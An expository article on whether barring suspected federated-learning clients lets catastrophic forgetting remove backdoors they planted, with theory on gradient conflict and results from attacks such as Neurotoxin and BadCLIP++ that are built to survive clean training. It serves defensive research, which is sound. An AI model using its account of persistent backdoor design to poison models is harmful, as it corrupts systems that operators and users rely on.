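# Catastrophic forgetting as a passive defence in federated learning: whether excluding suspected clients erases what they taught the model

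## Federated learning, poisoned clients and the idea of forgetting by exclusion

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each *client*, a device such as a phone or car, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central *server*, which averages the clients' changes into a shared *global model*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) gives Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's voice assistant Siri as examples of its use.

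The server has to average contributions that it cannot check. A client controlled by an attacker can teach the global model something harmful, and by the time anyone suspects that client, its contribution is already in the model. The easiest response is to bar the client and continue training with the others. Neural networks tend to lose behaviours that training no longer reinforces, so the harmful behaviour may fade without further effort, but how far a defender can rely on this is an empirical question.

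### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg. It proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random subset of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (weights) $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch, works out how the error changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats, often passing over its data several times.
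3. The client sends back its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its trained weights and $w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its data, and adds the result to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_k$$

Take a single weight that stands at 0.500, and a round with three clients, of which C is malicious.

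| Client | Examples | Share | Update | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5 | +0.02 | +0.010 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.080 |

The weight moves to 0.587. Without C it would have moved to about 0.509, so C accounts for nearly all of the movement while holding a fifth of the data. C could increase its influence by multiplying its update by five before sending it, which would cancel the one-fifth share. It could also inflate that share, because the server relies on C to report how many examples it holds. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) gives all clients equal weight for this reason.

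Now suppose the server bars C. The next average has no term for C, but it starts from 0.587, and nothing subtracts the 0.080. A and B also compute their next updates at 0.587, so C's contribution already affects theirs. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call this spread "knowledge permeation". The weight will move back only if training on A's and B's data moves it.

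### What a malicious client can teach

*Poisoning* means corrupting a model by manipulating its training data or updates. The attacker's aim affects how easily the defender notices the attack and how easily the model recovers from it.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, ran one such attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The poisoned model classified 31.3% of test images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a model trained without the malicious clients, a difference any operator would notice.

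In label flipping, a malicious client changes the labels of its training data and leaves the inputs alone. The aim can be to cause a specific error. Liu and Papadimitratos, for example, study cars that jointly train a road-surface classifier, where malicious cars relabel severely uneven roads as smooth. Label flipping can also be used to degrade the whole model, as in the experiments in *FedUP* (2025).

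A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the *trigger*. The trigger can be artificial, like the small red X that Zhao and colleagues stamped in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, or it can occur naturally in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that classifies every car that has a racing stripe as a bird and handles other pictures normally.

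Most research on removing poison uses backdoors as its test case, which makes sense because backdoors are hard to notice and an attacker needs few clients to plant one. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor run of Zhao and colleagues, the trigger worked 88.2% of the time, yet the poisoned model was 83.9% accurate on clean images, within a point of the unpoisoned model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task with one malicious client selected in one round. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, they needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400.

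Backdoors are also easier to measure than label flipping, because a model never trained on the trigger almost never shows the backdoor behaviour. Label flipping aims to make the model mistake a source class for a target class, and a model can make that error without an attack when images of the two classes look alike, as some gravel and asphalt do. Liu and Papadimitratos found that with no attacker, one of their networks classified between 3% and 10% of source-class images as the target class, depending on the task.

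Backdoors are also a harder test of passive forgetting than flipped labels. Benign clients (those that train honestly) hold correctly labelled pictures of uneven roads, so their ordinary training directly contradicts a flipped label. Few or none of them hold pictures with the attacker's red X, so their training rarely, if ever, contradicts the backdoor directly.

### A fault that a defender might use

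Catastrophic forgetting has been known for decades. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it knew them all, then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that within five learning trials on the new facts, correct answers on the old ones dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten trials the network got 1% of the old facts right, and by the fifteenth it got none. People who learn two lists of word pairs in succession also forget some of the first list, but gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of recognition memory.

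Catastrophic forgetting was called catastrophic interference by McCloskey and Cohen. French traces it to the single set of weights in which a network stores everything it has learned, because changing those weights to learn new material also disturbs the old. Continual learning, the field that tries to build networks that can learn one thing after another, has long treated this as a central obstacle. The problem has persisted as networks have grown, and the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes modern deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

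Catastrophic forgetting looks useful to a defender. McCloskey and Cohen found that interference was catastrophic only when the network learned the two sets of material in sequence rather than together. While a malicious client takes part, the model learns the main task and the backdoor together, and each poisoned update reinforces the backdoor. Once the defender excludes that client, the model trains only on the main task and could forget the backdoor, as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the addition facts it had learned earlier.

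The analogy is loose, though, because the addition network switched to new material that strongly changed the same weights. After an exclusion, a federated model continues training on the same task, starting from weights that already suit that task, so they may change only slightly.

A second warning in French's review concerns how forgetting is measured. Early experimenters counted a fact as forgotten when the network no longer produced the right answer. Later researchers measured "savings", meaning how much faster the network relearned the old material than it had first learned it. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often, though not always, relearn it very quickly. A backdoor that no longer works may likewise have left traces in the model that let an attacker restore it with little training.

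### The passive defence as a procedure

To decide which clients to suspect, servers usually look for updates that stand apart from the rest, using distances, similarities or clustering. However, backdoored updates can be statistically close to benign ones, as *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. One noisy round is weak evidence, so some schemes keep a running score for each client. Liu and Papadimitratos start each client at 0.80, add 0.05 when its update looks clean, and subtract 0.15 for a first flag, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. A client is excluded when its score reaches zero, which takes three consecutive flags. These methods require the server to know which client sent each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, prevents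 the server from knowing this.

The server then applies *exclusion*, which means it bars the suspect from all later rounds and leaves the global model as it is. Training continues with the remaining clients. This can take almost no extra work, because operators often keep updating federated models throughout deployment anyway. Any loss of the backdoor that results from this continued training alone is called *passive forgetting*, or natural forgetting by some researchers.

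The final step is to test whether the backdoor still works. This is easy in experiments because the researchers planted the backdoor and can produce inputs that trigger it. The operator of a real server usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run the test and have to assume that a forgetting curve measured in someone else's experiment also applies to their model.

The alternatives all change more than the client list. Rollback restores a saved global model from before the suspect first took part and throws away every round since; retraining starts again from fresh weights without the suspect, and *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) notes that this assumes the original clients and resources are still available. Active unlearning alters the existing model or its training on purpose to remove the client's influence, for instance by subtracting its stored updates. (Liu and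 colleagues use "passive unlearning" for something else, namely any removal in which the departing client takes no part, even if the server intervenes heavily.)

### What researchers measure

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. If $X^*$ is a set of triggered test inputs, $y^*$ the attacker's chosen label and $f(x)$ the model's answer to input $x$, then

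$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y^*\}|}{|X^*|}$$

Some researchers, including Lachnit and Karame, call this backdoor accuracy. *Main-task accuracy* is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

*Lifespan* turns the decay of ASR into a single number. Lachnit and Karame define it for a threshold $\gamma$ and an attack that ends in round $t_0$:

$$\text{Span}_\gamma = \max\{t : \text{ASR}_t > \gamma\} - t_0$$

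If the threshold is 50%, the attack ends in round 200 and ASR last exceeds 50% in round 260, the lifespan is 60 rounds. Because the formula uses the last round above the threshold, the lifespan also includes any rounds in between when ASR temporarily fell below it. If the experiment stops while ASR is still above the threshold, the true lifespan could be much longer than the recorded one.

Lifespans also depend on which clients remain in training. Clients' data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same distribution. In McMahan and colleagues' formal version, if the designer assigns examples to clients at random, the expected error on any one client's data equals the error on all clients' data combined. Data are *non-IID* when they differ from client to client, which is normal because people photograph and type different things.

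Simulations usually produce non-IID data with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. For each class, the simulator draws the share that each client receives. When the parameter *α* is small, most of a class goes to a few clients, and as *α* grows, the split approaches IID. Liu and Papadimitratos use an *α* of 1.0 by default, Zhao and colleagues use 0.5 for their non-IID runs, and Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) go down to 0.1 in *Federated Unlearning*.

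The last point of comparison is the *retrained reference*, the model that training from the start without the excluded clients would have produced. *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (2022) treats it as the "gold standard" of removal.

### Two standards of success

"The ASR has fallen" and "the model matches the retrained reference" are different claims, and the second is much stronger. Romandini and colleagues define it through what an observer could extract from the two models. Write $w^u$ for the model after removal, $w^r$ for the retrained one and $g$ for any function that reads information out of a model. Removal is approximately complete when

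$$\text{KL}\big(g(w^u),\, g(w^r)\big) < \epsilon$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The definition compares distributions because training is random, and even two honest retraining runs would not yield identical weights.

A model can pass the ASR test and still have lost some of its useful learning. Zhao and colleagues compared several active methods for removing a backdoor from a handwritten-digit model. Three of them left an ASR between 0.5% and 1.1%, close to the retrained reference's 0.3%, but their main-task accuracy was between 90.4% and 93.7%, compared with 97.8% for the reference.

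The mismatch can also lie in what the model remembers. Romandini and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without one honest client. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, with IID data, the two models had nearly equal test accuracy, 78.7% and 79.4%. On that client's own training images, the model that had seen them scored 87.0% and the other 76.8%, a difference that test accuracy alone would not have shown.

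This explains how two claims that seem to conflict can both be true. Lachnit and Karame write that catastrophic forgetting makes a backdoor fade once benign clients continue training, while Romandini and colleagues conclude that it is not a reliable way to remove a client. Lachnit and Karame track the attack success rate. Romandini and colleagues instead had an honest client leave a simulated federation of 500 after 50 rounds and compared the model with the retrained reference. The departed client's influence was still visible 50 rounds later with IID data, but disappeared within a few rounds with strongly non-IID data.

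ASR is the right first measure for someone worried about the backdoor. The retrained reference still matters, partly because it shows how low ASR can reasonably go. If a clean model classifies 5% of wet roads as "dry", zero is the wrong target. The reference also matters because of savings, since a model that differs from it may still hold traces that a returning attacker could build on, even when its ASR is low. Privacy law sets a stricter test, because a person who withdraws their data wants its influence gone whether or not it did harm.

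A single curve of falling ASR therefore shows less than it seems to. We need to know which kinds of poisoned knowledge fade after exclusion, how many rounds that takes, and under what data, model and training conditions it happens.

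## How benign training overwrites a backdoor, and when it leaves it alone

Benign clients train to reduce errors on their own data, and any effect on a backdoor is incidental. This training weakens the backdoor when the main task and the backdoor require opposite changes to the same weights. If they depend on different weights, benign training can continue indefinitely without affecting the backdoor.

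### The inner-product rule

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. $L_{ben}$ is the loss on benign clients' data, and $L_{bd}$ is the loss on triggered inputs, scored against the attacker's chosen label. A low $L_{bd}$ means the backdoor works.

The *gradient* of a loss lists its slope with respect to every weight. Let $g_{ben}$ and $g_{bd}$ be the two gradients at the current weights $w$. A benign step with learning rate (step size) $\eta$ moves the model to $w - \eta\, g_{ben}$, and for a small step a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the backdoor loss:

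$$L_{bd}(w - \eta\, g_{ben}) - L_{bd}(w) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{bd},\, g_{ben}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1 and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 0), so raising the first weight strengthens the backdoor. Three benign gradients then have three different effects.

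| Benign gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | −0.5 | +0.05 | Conflict: the step erodes it |
| (0, 0.3) | 0 | 0 | Orthogonality: the step leaves it alone |
| (−0.5, 0.3) | +0.5 | −0.05 | Alignment: the step reinforces it |

The same rule applies to a whole federated round, with the averaged update in place of $-\eta\, g_{ben}$, but it is less accurate because that update is larger.

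*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model's weights and a clean model's. It calls the effect of another set of weight changes positive transfer if they reinforce the backdoor and negative transfer if they weaken it. A defender can use negative transfer.

The more common worry is that backdoor and benign gradients are orthogonal. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that earlier work identified this orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. This makes sense because a backdoor that conflicted strongly with the main task would be hard to plant without lowering clean accuracy, so the backdoors that stay hidden will tend to be those that benign training disturbs least.

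### One trigger weight in a linear model

A linear model makes it possible to calculate how fast the erosion goes. Let the model predict a number

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + v\,t$$

where $x$ holds the ordinary features and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A clean model has $v = 0$. The attacker has raised $v$, so the trigger now adds $v$ to every prediction. To isolate the trigger weight, hold the other weights at their clean optimum and assume that they predict perfectly there, so $w \cdot x = y$.

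With the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$, a correctly labelled example without the trigger has zero error, and one with the trigger has an error of exactly $v$. If a fraction $p$ of benign examples contain the trigger feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}p v^2$ and its slope is $pv$. A benign step therefore gives

$$v \;\to\; v - \eta p v = (1 - \eta p)\,v$$

The trigger weight shrinks by the same factor at every step, so it has a half-life:

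$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - \eta p)} \approx \frac{0.693}{\eta p}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$, each step multiplies the trigger weight by 0.999, so the weight halves in about 693 steps, or about 35 rounds if clients take 20 steps per round. A trigger ten times rarer has a half-life ten times as long. $p$ is above zero for a natural trigger such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' racing stripe, because some benign clients will have striped cars labelled "car", but it may be zero for an artificial trigger such as the red X.

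When $p = 0$, the factor is exactly 1 and nothing changes, however long the benign clients train. The usual exception is *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. With a coefficient of 0.0005 and the same learning rate, the factor is 0.99995 and the half-life is about 13,900 steps, or nearly 700 rounds of 20 steps.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, proved a more general version of the $p = 0$ result. They studied linear regression with more weights than training examples, where a model can fit all its data exactly. They trained a model on all the data, then *fine-tuned* it by continuing training on only the data they wanted to keep. They compared this model with one retrained without the unwanted data. If the kept and unwanted data use separate features, fine-tuning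 doesn't change the model, so it still fits the unwanted data perfectly, whereas the retrained model does not.

Their second theorem gives the same result when the two sets share some features. The original model already fits the retained data with zero error, so the gradient on those data is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. The theorem also assumes that one set of true weights explains both sets of data, so the retained examples never conflict with the unwanted ones. Correctly labelled benign examples that contain the trigger do conflict with the backdoor, which is why the weight shrinks when $p$ is above zero.

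Something similar happens in real networks. Ding and colleagues tried to remove one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A network retrained without that class misclassified all images of it, whereas the original network misclassified only 8.4% of them after fine-tuning.

### Interference through shared weights

The linear model in one respect underestimates how easily benign training can overwrite a backdoor in a deep network, because it gives the trigger its own weight. In a deep network, the trigger's signal passes through layers that also process ordinary inputs, and benign training changes those layers even if no benign client has ever seen the trigger.

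The smallest example has one hidden unit. Let the ordinary feature $s$ and the trigger $t$ feed into it with weights $a$ and $b$, and let the output multiply the result by $u$:

$$\hat{y} = u\,(a s + b t)$$

The trigger adds $ub$ to the output. Initially $u = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so it adds 2. Benign examples all have $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, and their correct answer is 0.8, but the model initially gives 1. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero because $t$ is zero, so $b$ stays at 2. The gradients with respect to $u$ and $a$ are not zero, so with small steps both weights fall together until their product is 0.8, at about 0.894 each. The trigger now adds $0.894 \times 2$, or about 1.79.

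Benign training has weakened the backdoor by a tenth without any triggered examples. It then stops because the benign error is zero, which leaves the other nine tenths of the backdoor in place. If the correct answer had been 1.2 instead of 0.8, $u$ would have risen to about 1.095 and the trigger's effect would have grown to 2.19.

Interference through shared weights can help or harm a backdoor, and it lasts only while the main task still has something to learn. It usually does harm, partly because an attacker has normally trained the backdoor until its loss is close to a minimum, where moving the weights in almost any direction raises the loss. The inner-product rule misses this because $g_{bd}$ is close to zero at a minimum, so the predicted change is close to zero too. The actual increase depends on how steeply the backdoor loss curves upwards around the minimum.

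*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measured this curvature on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary backdoor and for versions that avoid the weights benign clients change most. The ordinary backdoor had the highest curvature and a shorter lifespan. This is a correlation across a few settings of one attack, but it is what one would expect.

Zhang and colleagues also give a simple explanation of why backdoors vanish. Suppose the attacker's model differs from the global model in a single weight, which the attacker has raised. If the main task also uses that weight, any later round may lower it again, so the backdoor's chance of having survived falls with every round. With a 5% chance of erasure per round, for example, just under half of such backdoors would survive 14 rounds. Zhang and colleagues' attack exploits the fact that erasure is much less likely in each round if benign clients hardly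 ever update the weight.

### A theorem that says fine-tuning works

The most direct theoretical support for passive forgetting comes from Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. Their setting is a single model rather than a federation. An attacker poisons a fraction $\rho$ of the training data once, and the owner later fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution. The poisoned model $w_{mix}$ minimises a mixture of the two losses:

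$$L_{mix} = \rho\, L_{bd} + (1 - \rho)\, L_{ben}$$

They assume that both losses are *strongly convex*. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount, so it has exactly one minimum. Let $\mu_{ben}$ and $\mu_{bd}$ be those minimum curvatures, and let $w^*$ be the minimum of the benign loss. The first result limits how far the poison can have moved the model:

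$$\|w_{mix} - w^*\| \le \frac{\rho\,\|\nabla L_{bd}(w^*)\|}{\rho\,\mu_{bd} + (1 - \rho)\,\mu_{ben}}$$

The numerator contains the slope of the backdoor loss at the clean optimum, which measures how strongly the attacker's data push the model away from there. The theorem then states that stochastic gradient descent on clean data, with a learning rate that falls as $1/(\mu_{ben}\,k)$ at step $k$, comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of $w^*$ after

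$$\frac{\rho\,\beta_{bd}}{\epsilon\,\big(\rho\,\mu_{bd} + (1 - \rho)\,\mu_{ben}\big)}$$

steps, where $\beta_{bd}$ limits how quickly the slope of the backdoor loss can change. More poison means more steps. If the two minimum curvatures are equal, the number of steps is simply proportional to $\rho$, so doubling the poisoned fraction doubles the time needed. Halving the permitted distance doubles it as well.

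The exact step count is less certain than the general conclusion, because the end of the proof replaces the slope $\|\nabla L_{bd}(w^*)\|$ with $\beta_{bd}$, which the smoothness assumption justifies only if the backdoor loss has its own minimum within one unit of $w^*$. The theorem also concerns the distance between weights, not ASR, although a model close enough to a clean optimum should behave like a clean model.

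The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of strong convexity. In the linear example, the curvature of the benign loss along the trigger weight is exactly $p$. Assuming strong convexity therefore means assuming that benign data already penalise the trigger weight, and the theorem does not apply when $p = 0$. Weight decay restores strong convexity, but only with the tiny curvature that produced the half-life of 13,900 steps.

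Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, proved a federated result that shows how much depends on this assumption. They compare the global model after $n$ rounds, $w_n$, with the model $w_n^{-c}$ that the same rounds would have produced without client $c$. If $d_s$ is the amount by which the client shifted the average in round $s$, and every client takes $K$ local steps per round, then

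$$\|w_n - w_n^{-c}\| \le \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{K(n-s-1)}\, d_s$$

An excluded client adds no new terms to this sum, and every later round multiplies the old ones by $B^K$. The factor $B$ is below 1 for strongly convex losses, equal to 1 for merely convex losses, and above 1 for non-convex losses, which include those of deep networks. After 50 further rounds of 20 steps each, the bound on the client's old influence falls to 37% of its original size if $B = 0.999$, but grows to 2.7 times that size if $B = 1.001$. The influence itself may not grow, since this is only an upper limit, but the bound no longer guarantees that it fades.

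Deep networks also lack a unique minimum. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that when a model has more weights than it needs to fit its data, many settings of those weights can minimise the loss. Some of these settings may contain the backdoor and others may not. If a backdoored model is already at one of them, benign training will not move it to another, because the benign gradient there is zero.

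Li and colleagues tested their theory on deep networks, with mixed results. They planted three kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and then repeatedly fine-tuned the classifiers on clean images. ASR fell with successive updates, as the theorem suggests, but the poisoned fraction had a different effect. Backdoors survived longer as the fraction rose from a very low level, but beyond a certain point more poison shortened their survival, eventually to zero. This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which sets only an upper limit and so allows faster forgetting. The theorem does not explain it, though, and Li and colleagues left the question open.

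Their experiments also differ from the theorem in a way that favours forgetting. At each update they rotated the images a little further or shifted their colours, so the main task kept changing and the network always had more to learn. Even so, training for four times as long at each update helped only slightly. They suggest the weights may have become trapped in a local minimum, a low point from which small steps cannot escape. Earlier studies they cite found fine-tuning an unreliable defence for models whose task did not change.

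### What randomness in training contributes

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) examines how long a model keeps traces of individual training examples. The researchers tested for these traces with *membership inference*, an attack meant to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. They count an example as forgotten once the attack's success rate is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as the 50% expected from guessing.

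They first show that training without randomness never forgets in this sense. Their example is a model that estimates the average of a stream of numbers. At each step it moves towards the next number $x$:

$$\theta \to \theta - 2\eta\,(\theta - x)$$

If this is run twice on the same numbers in the same order, but with one number changed, each later step multiplies the gap between the two estimates by $1 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the gap shrinks quickly, by a fifth at every step, but never reaches zero. Someone who knows all the other data and their order can repeat the calculation and tell the two runs apart at any later time. Jagielski and colleagues tried this attack on a simple classifier of clothing images. For examples seen in the fifth pass through the data, the attack was still right 97% of the time after 95 passes. They attribute the other 3% to small random variations in the hardware's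 arithmetic.

If each run instead draws its later numbers at random, and the observer does not know which numbers were drawn, random variation makes the gap hard to detect. Suppose the numbers come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one run begins with a step towards +1 while the other begins with a step towards −1. With $\eta = 0.1$, their estimates start 0.4 apart. After ten more steps the average gap is about 0.04, while random sampling makes each estimate vary with a standard deviation of about 0.33. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a standard measure of how well anyone can distinguish the two runs is at most proportional to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. The limit is higher for unusual examples, which fits their finding that networks forget outliers more slowly.

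This randomness matters more to a defender when comparing the model with the retrained reference than when measuring ASR. In the averaging example, the influence of the changed number shrinks just as fast with or without randomness, and a backdoor that shrank like that would soon stop working either way. Randomness hides the influence that remains, and it acts only on weights that benign examples reach. In the linear model with $p = 0$, every batch of benign data has a zero gradient for the trigger weight, so the order of the batches doesn't affect that weight.

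The same researchers saw the gap between behaviour and traces in a large image classifier. They inserted a batch of hard examples ten times during training. After 20,000 further steps, the network's accuracy on them had levelled off, so by the usual measure it had forgotten them. But when the membership attack flagged an example as training data, it was still right about 70% of the time.

Jagielski and colleagues also constructed a case in which new data do not remove the influence of a single early example, even with random sampling. It uses k-means, a method that sorts points into a fixed number of groups and places a centre at the average of each. The data form three clusters on a line, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but k-means is limited to two groups here, so the middle cluster must join one of its neighbours.

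The first batch of data contains ten points from each outer cluster and, in one version, a single extra point at −0.01. Without that point, the two centres are near −1 and 1, the boundary is near 0, and most of the middle cluster will fall on the right. The extra point is slightly closer to the left-hand centre, so it joins that group and pulls the centre to about −0.91. This moves the boundary to about 0.045, so most of the middle cluster will fall on the left. The next hundred points from each cluster reinforce whichever grouping the method has started. In 200 trials, an attacker who looked only at the final grouping could tell with 97% accuracy whether the extra point had been there.

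The example is artificial, and the image, speech and language models in the same study did forget. But the example shows that non-convex training can preserve an early influence indefinitely, because a single training point can determine which of several stable solutions the model reaches. A malicious client that takes part early in training might have a similar effect.

### When clean training does not lower ASR

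An attacker can also try to make the benign gradient reinforce the backdoor. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They added a small pattern resembling a QR code to 1,500 of 500,000 training images and inserted descriptions of bananas into their captions, so that the model would identify any image with the pattern as a banana.

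Their analysis extends the inner-product rule by one term. If $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the backdoor loss along the path of a clean training step, then

$$\Delta L_{bd} \le -\eta\,\langle g_{bd},\, g_{ben}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{ben}\|^2$$

The second term is the damage that any movement of the weights can do to a well-trained backdoor. For the right-hand side to be zero or less, the inner product must be positive and the step small enough:

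$$\eta \le \frac{2\,\langle g_{bd},\, g_{ben}\rangle}{\kappa\,\|g_{ben}\|^2}$$

Under these conditions a clean step cannot raise the backdoor loss, so there is no reason to expect the attack success rate to fall. Orthogonal gradients alone do not guarantee this, because they leave only the curvature term, which can still raise the loss.

To get a positive inner product, the attack makes triggered images look like real bananas to the model. CLIP represents every image as a point in a high-dimensional space. The attack gathers the triggered images into a tight cluster and moves its centre towards the centre of the real banana images. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance left between those two centres, and $m$ the distance from the real bananas to the centre of all other images. Liang and colleagues prove that the benign and backdoor gradients do not oppose each other if $m > c\,\varepsilon$,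 where $c$ is at least 1 and measures how unevenly changes in the weights move points in different directions. Clean training that separates bananas from other things then moves the triggered images with the bananas.

The two gradients were weakly aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of batches. After clean fine-tuning, it averaged 0.045 and was positive in 92% of batches. For BadCLIP, the group's earlier attack, it averaged −0.001 and was positive in 42% of batches.

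These numbers are too small for the bound to explain the attack's persistence by itself. Liang and colleagues estimated the highest curvature of the backdoor loss at 160,000. If the two gradients were equally long, a cosine of 0.035 would guarantee that the backdoor survives only at learning rates below about 0.0000004. The fine-tuning runs used 0.0000045, about ten times that limit. They also used an optimiser that rescales the gradients, which the bound does not cover. The bound is a sufficient condition, so a backdoor can survive without meeting it.

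After ten passes of fine-tuning on 100,000 clean image–caption pairs, the new attack still had an ASR of 99.99%. BadCLIP, whose gradients were almost exactly orthogonal to the benign ones on average, fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. A simple patch trigger fell from 97.0% to 64.5%, and a trigger that subtly warps the whole image fell from 98.4% to 32.5%. The attackers in these experiments had far more control over training than a malicious client has, and they attacked a large pretrained model that fine-tuning changed only gently. But the BadCLIP result suggests that a backdoor can withstand a good deal of clean training even when the benign gradients don't reinforce it.

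## How fast backdoors fade after the attacker is gone

Benign training has erased a backdoor within about ten rounds in some federated experiments, but in others the backdoor still worked after more than nine hundred. This range comes partly from real differences between attacks and partly from how researchers set up their experiments, and the two are hard to separate.

### After a single poisoned update

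Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the simplest case, in which one malicious client sends one update, scaled up to survive the averaging, and never takes part again. They followed the global model for five rounds before the attack and 95 rounds after it. Backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% as soon as the server averaged in the update, then declined gradually.

Some backdoors faded faster than others. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped wall faded more slowly than one triggered by green cars, probably because green cars look more like the benign clients' pictures. In the word-prediction model, backdoors faded faster if the opening phrase was common, such as "like driving", or if the attacker's chosen last word was fairly rare, such as "Jeep". Even a poor word-prediction backdoor kept working for more than 20 rounds.

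The accuracy of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack, then rose again with no attacker present. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model close to the current global model but surrounded by models without the backdoor. Benign clients take larger steps, so they first move the global model away from the backdoored one. But the attack has already moved the global model in the backdoor's direction, and further training tends to bring it back to weights that contain the backdoor. A defender who tested during the dip would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

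Backdoors also tend to last longer when they are planted later in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one word-prediction backdoor, which completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", at different points in a 10,000-round run. The model quickly forgot backdoors planted in the earliest rounds, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. Early on, all the benign clients teach the model the same common patterns, so their updates add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect what is peculiar to each client's data and largely cancel out when averaged. Passive forgetting is therefore a weaker defence for a model already in use, which is usually past the stage at which it forgets fastest.

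### The Neurotoxin experiments

The most detailed measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared an ordinary backdoor with Neurotoxin, their version that avoids the weights benign clients change most. Their main task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, using an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. Ten of the 8,000 simulated clients took part in each round, and during the attack one of the ten was malicious. The server also applied *norm clipping*, which shrinks any update larger than a set size, so no client could overwhelm the others through the size of its update.

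The shortest attack lasted 40 rounds, the fewest the ordinary backdoor needed to reach 100% accuracy on all the triggers. After the attack stopped, the ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% within 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The Neurotoxin backdoor's accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

Those results cover one set of trigger phrases and one attack length. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets, which made the model insult people from named places, people of named skin colours, and roads in named places. They also ran longer attacks. The table gives lifespans at the 50% threshold, with the ordinary backdoor first and Neurotoxin second.

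| Trigger phrases about | 40-round attack | 60-round attack | 80-round attack | 100-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from named places | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| People of named skin colours | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
| Roads in named places | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

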